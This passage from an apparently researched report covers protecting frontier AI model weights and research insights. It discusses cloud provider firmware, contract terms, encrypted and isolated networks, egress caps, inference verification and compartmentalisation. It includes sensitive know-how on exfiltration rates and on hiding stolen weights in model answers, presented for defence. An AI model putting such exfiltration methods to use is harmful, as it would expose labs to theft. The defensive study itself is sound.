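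Most of these faults were in server software and settings, so they are weak evidence of how old the providers' routers are. But a provider that neglects its servers for two years may well neglect its switches too. Reputation was only a partial guide, since Microsoft's Azure, one of the better-rated clouds, had a chip driver below the recommended minimum version.

Advanced network cards are a particular problem because they contain a small computer with its own operating system. Reinstalling the server's software doesn't replace the card's, so one customer's tampering could still be there when the next customer uses the server. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall the card's software and firmware between customers.

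A lab could put these demands in a contract:

| Contract term | How the lab could check | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A list of devices with firmware versions and support dates | Visit the site and compare a sample with the list | That the list stays accurate after the visit |
| Patch deadlines, with a search for intruders before patching | Ask for dated records and the evidence collected | The skill of the provider's investigators |
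| A management network that tenants can't reach | Test access from the lab's own rented machines | The provider's own staff and contractors |
| Fresh firmware on servers and network cards at handover | Compare it with the manufacturer's published versions | Parts whose firmware a tenant can't read |
| Copies of logs from devices that carry the lab's traffic | Agree on a harmless change and see whether it appears | That the devices record everything important |
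| Prompt notice of any break-in | Very little, until one happens | The provider's honesty and ability to notice |

FedRAMP, the US government's cloud programme, offers a partial model. After the Firestarter implant was discovered, FedRAMP (2026) gave cloud companies about a day and a half to find their exposed Cisco firewalls, check them and patch those that showed no sign of a break-in. The companies then had until April 29 to unplug the firewalls briefly, which removes the implant, and report to FedRAMP. They also had to notify their government customers. A lab could ask for the same steps whenever CISA issues an emergency order.

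The model's weakness is that providers report on themselves. In the F5 case, FedRAMP told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it didn't respond. A lab's contract should treat a missing response as a failure to report.

FedRAMP is increasing the penalties for providers that don't follow its rules. In April it threatened only to name them publicly. Its new rules on evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities take effect on December 7, 2026, and providers that still don't follow them after March 7, 2027 will lose their certification. This helps a lab only if the certification covers the cluster it rents, which the lab should confirm before relying on it.

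Large customers can demand more. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs rent whole machines and generally give the operator only read-only access to the lab's systems. Smaller customers have less bargaining power, but outside pressure can work. When providers ignored the testers or argued with them, SemiAnalysis told the providers' customers and investors, and every provider fixed its faults or confirmed a fix within 90 days.

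A lab has the most influence over a data centre provider before it signs the contract. Once a training run is under way, a threat to leave over an unpatched switch is not very credible, because moving to another data centre could take months. A more useful contract would require the provider to keep spare devices on site and replace a suspect one within days, at its own expense.

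## Designing networks that do not trust their devices

A lab that patches promptly, replaces old equipment on time and reads its logs can still lose control of a router to a state with a zero-day exploit. Some network designs, often called *zero trust*, therefore assume that an attacker controls some of the devices. In these designs, a machine gets no access merely because of its position on the network, and the safety of an asset never depends on a single router or firewall.

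An intruder on a router can read, alter, redirect or drop the traffic that passes through it. Encryption stops the intruder from reading the traffic and makes alterations detectable. Segmentation, isolation and limits on outgoing data restrict where the intruder can go and how much they can take. None of these measures stops the intruder from dropping traffic, so they protect secrecy much better than availability.

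### Encryption from end to end

With end-to-end encryption, only the sending machine and the intended recipient can read the data, so every router, switch and carrier in between handles it in encrypted form. A tunnel between two office firewalls is weaker because the firewalls hold the keys.

The two ends must also verify each other's identity before they agree on an encryption key. Otherwise an intruder on a router could pose as the recipient, read the data and pass it on. Certificates prevent this as long as each certificate's private key stays on the machines at the ends.

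In an ordinary AI server, the main processor decrypts incoming data and hands it to the AI chips in readable form, so anyone who controls the server can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it reaches the chip. Under their draft SL5 standard, the chip blocks the main processor's access to part of the chip's memory, then decrypts the data there. It encrypts the results before it restores access. The sender can also demand a signed record of the chip's identity and firmware before sending anything, a check called *attestation*. Chips also have to encrypt what they send one another, so an intruder on a back-end switch would get nothing readable.

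This would solve much of the problem of a rented data centre, where the landlord runs the switches and the management network. But current chips don't fully provide it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. A lab has to ask for such features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, because a patch can't add them later. A cluster installed today may therefore lack them for as long as it runs.

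For traffic between sites, the draft adds *inline encryptors*, devices at the edge of each facility that encrypt everything leaving it. It requires at least two in series, from different suppliers, on each connection between facilities. This follows the "Rule of Two" from an NSA programme for protecting classified data with commercial products. The second device encrypts the first one's output, so an attacker who can defeat one supplier's product still has to defeat the other's. If each product had an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. That chance would be higher if the two products shared a chip or a software library.

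The encryptors also need validation to at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption modules. Level 3 includes protection against someone physically opening the module. FedRAMP also requires validated encryption, but Thiergart and colleagues deliberately set a higher level. They leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryptor, called Type 1, for the government and its contractors, and the draft suggests that a lab use these if the government cooperates.

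Encryption has a drawback for defenders, because a firewall that cannot read traffic cannot search it for stolen documents. The lab has to do that search on the machines that send and receive the traffic. On the network, it can do little more than monitor where data goes and how much is sent.

### Segmentation

Encrypting traffic doesn't help if an intruder can log in to the machine that decrypts it. Segmentation reduces the number of machines from which an intruder can try to log in. Suppose a lab has 1,000 machines and only 20 need to reach the weights. If the weight store accepts connections only from those 20, an intruder has to take over one of them or steal its identity, instead of being able to start from any of the 1,000.

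The protection that segmentation gives against a hostile device depends on what enforces it. Virtual segmentation, as in NVIDIA's reference design, relies on switch settings, which an intruder on a switch can change. Physical segmentation gives each network its own switches and cables, with a few guarded connections between networks. The draft standard requires both physical and logical separation around the systems that hold the most sensitive weights.

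Checking the identity behind every request adds a barrier that an intruder can't remove by changing a switch's settings, but it fails if the intruder has stolen valid credentials. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on the protections for Claude Opus 4, an employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. These requirements make one stolen account less likely to expose the weights.

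Virtual segmentation costs little in equipment, but somebody has to work out which systems need to communicate. Engineers then ask for exceptions when a rule blocks their work, and temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. Anthropic's report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which suggests that this happens even at a lab that takes the problem seriously.

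### Isolation and Weight Enclaves

The draft goes further with an "SL5 Network" that has no link to any external network and no component that the public can reach. A lab would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on this network, which can include several data centres and offices, such as one in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Including offices matters for staffing. Thiergart said in 2025 that moving all the leading engineers to a data centre in the desert would be extremely hard.

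Within this network are *Weight Enclaves*, smaller isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, normally one building. Training, running and fine-tuning a protected model all happen there, as does research into its internal workings. The rules are strict:

- Only approved software runs in an enclave, after testing and with a valid digital signature.
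- Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there.
- A lab may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.
- Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the secured area needs a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.

Ordinary rules for American intelligence facilities demand that kind of conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Suppose someone tampered with a switch before it reached the San Francisco office. The switch has no route to the internet, so the attacker can't control it or receive data from it that way. The weights are behind another boundary, which admits requests and signed code but lets little data out. The attacker might still read researchers' notes on the office network, but would need a person or some hidden channel to get them out of the building.

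Isolation is never complete, because people have to bring in data from outside. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with human review of suspicious material. They concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Patches would presumably go through the same staging area, so devices on an isolated network would take longer to fix.

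### Capping what can leave

An *egress limit* is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file in bits divided by the permitted rate. With an invented weight file of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and an invented 20-kilobyte description of a training method, the times are:

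| What the thief takes | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 terabytes | About 185 days | About 27 minutes |
| Description of a method, 20 kilobytes | 0.16 seconds | 16 millionths of a second |

Stealing the weights would take half a year at the lower rate, giving the lab time to notice, but could take about an hour at the higher one. An egress limit protects weights but not insights, because a description of the method can be sent almost instantly at either rate.

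Even 185 days may not be enough on its own. The attackers who put Firestarter on a federal agency's firewall still had access more than five months later. At 1 megabit per second, they could have taken about 1.6 of the 2 terabytes in five months. Doing so would have used the link's whole capacity, which should be conspicuous, and this is why Thiergart and colleagues want monitoring as well as a cap. The cap also has to cover all exits together, because ten exits limited to 1 megabit per second each would cut the 185 days to 18.5.

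The draft requires the limit to be enforced in hardware, so that it holds even if the theft goes undetected. It doesn't give a number and lists the right thresholds as an open question. A lab would choose its limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

All this depends on the weights being much larger than the output that legitimately needs to leave, as the draft acknowledges. A lab can help by shrinking that output inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only a research plan for a weaker model to carry out. Research on compression also affects how low the cap on outgoing data must be, since both legitimate output and stolen weights may turn out to fit into less data.

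### Serving customers

The assumption is weakest for a lab that sells access to its models. If 50 million people each receive five 2-kilobyte answers a day, the lab sends out 500 gigabytes a day. A cap high enough to permit that traffic would be enough to send out the 2-terabyte weight file in four days. An attacker who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

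Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence against attackers who hide stolen model weights in the model's answers. A separate, better-protected server re-runs requests and checks whether the model would have produced the answers that were sent out. Hiding data changes the answers, so the check limits how much an attacker can hide undetected. For a 1-terabyte model at a company sending out about a terabyte a day, the estimated time needed to steal the model undetected rises from about one day to more than 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

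A very slow theft of a model may be commercially worthless, because the model will be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would remain dangerous even after better ones appeared.

The SL5 draft avoids the problem by covering only internal use. Its main case is a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running models for users at all. A lab could perhaps keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centres, but it would give up the revenue from the strongest one.

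### Training across several sites

Egress limits conflict with training one model at several sites. Each site works on part of the task, and the sites regularly exchange updates to combine their results. These updates can be about as large as the model's weights, and with standard methods the chips exchange them at every step of training, often within seconds. At 1 megabit per second, a single 2-terabyte update would take 185 days, as long as stealing weights of the same size. A limiter that only measures volume therefore cannot allow the updates while blocking a theft.

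Under the draft, anything too large for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. A drive carrying 2 terabytes that takes a day to arrive delivers an average of 185 megabits per second, which is far too slow for standard training. Thiergart and colleagues offer one "speculative" alternative, in which sites train separately by reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts) and exchange updates by courier once a day. They accept that distributed training may prove infeasible under these rules.

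The obvious solution would be to allow fast encrypted links between enclaves, but the draft leaves open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several validated encryptors in series. If so, the draft could relax its ban on direct links. Otherwise, labs would have to do each large training run at one site or find training methods that need much less communication. The security of the links that the draft already permits between offices and data centres would also be in doubt, although those carry less valuable traffic.

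The restriction would affect labs now, since clusters of more than 100,000 chips often span several buildings. If neighbouring buildings on one campus can count as a single facility, a lab could protect the cables between them and keep most of its current methods.

### What labs have adopted

Of the statements on egress limits discussed here, Anthropic's are the most detailed. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its weights. Unusual outgoing traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised many of its other systems. It gave no rates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for its models.

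The company also reported that setting limits required its staff to find out what data was leaving and why, which improved their ability to detect intrusions. Its longer report described the controls as experimental and as preparation for possibly moving weights to isolated networks.

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent also lists egress controls among the protections for its weights, without saying how strict they are.

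Progress towards isolation has been uneven. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that in May the company was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It postponed studying them to work on more ordinary security improvements. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had done little on the matching physical security. It planned to put some systems for running models into isolated environments "in the near future". It has not published the productivity results, which other labs would most want to know.

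Anthropic also built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This idea is closely related to the defence for customer traffic.

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, labs may need these networks before anyone can supply them.

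### When encryptors and limiters fail or age

One objection is that encryptors and limiters are network devices too. Their firmware contains flaws, and their manufacturers will eventually stop supporting them. A lab that buys them may only have moved its weak link to a more expensive device.

The objection is partly right, particularly for encryptors, which need patches and timely replacement like any other device. Validation can also conflict with patching, because a FIPS certificate covers specific versions of a module and an urgent patch may install a version that has not been validated yet. A lab should decide in advance whether to put patching or validation first, and it should normally choose patching when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

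But there are far fewer of these devices than routers and switches. A lab with 400 network devices might have a dozen encryptors and limiters, few enough to inspect closely and replace early. Pairing encryptors from different suppliers also keeps a flaw in one from exposing the data. The strongest reply is that the limiter's cap can be built into hardware. An intruder on a firewall can raise a cap that is only a setting, but no software flaw can speed up a link whose hardware cannot carry more than 1 megabit per second, so the age of that hardware hardly matters. An engineer could still bypass the limiter by connecting a second cable, so the lab has to inspect the boundary as well as the device.

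A *fail-closed* encryptor stops all traffic when it breaks, which protects the data but cuts the link. Two in series fail about twice as often as one. If each is out of action 0.1% of the time, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year instead of nine. A second pair running in parallel would reduce that to a couple of minutes if failures were independent, but it doubles the number of encryptors to buy and patch. The draft does not settle which arrangement is best. A lab under pressure to finish a training run may be tempted to bypass a broken encryptor, and that risk is a better reason to buy the spare pair than the lost hours.

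### Compartments for insights

No cap on outbound data can stop a 20-kilobyte file, so protecting insights depends mainly on compartmentalisation. This is an informal habit at ISL2, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would turn it into rules that hold even when an intruder controls a device or account.

At ISL3, the lab documents its compartments, gives them code names and keeps a list of who may enter each one. Members sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and software monitors what passes between them. At ISL4, the lab encrypts each compartment separately, and the operating system, or the layer beneath it that runs virtual machines, also keeps them apart, so even an intruder with an administrator's account in one compartment can't open files in another.

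Shared systems can undo the separation. If one backup server holds every team's files, anyone who breaks into it can reach them all. Under ISL4, labs should minimise such sharing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's method to a member of another team who asks an innocent question. ISL4 also prohibits AI code assistants that run outside the lab's own systems.

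People who belong to many compartments are a similar weakness. Suppose a lab divides 300 researchers equally among ten compartments. A thief with one ordinary researcher's account gets about a tenth of the secrets. But if 20 senior people have access to everything, the thief needs only one of those 20 accounts to get every secret. ISL5 therefore bans anyone from belonging to more than one of the top compartments. It also puts the most protected insights on completely isolated networks, restricts travel and provides living quarters on site.

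Rules like these slow any research that combines several teams' ideas, and Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" for the industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts disagreed about advanced physical protection, such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought it essential for defending against states. They may have disagreed because the two groups had dealt with different attackers.

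Labs have adopted parts of this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, and that during development of its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered a project to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and find a way to protect them further. In April it chose two other projects, the isolated-network prototype and the system for checking model outputs. Anthropic omits some security details from the public version of its roadmap, so it may have taken up the work without disclosing it there.
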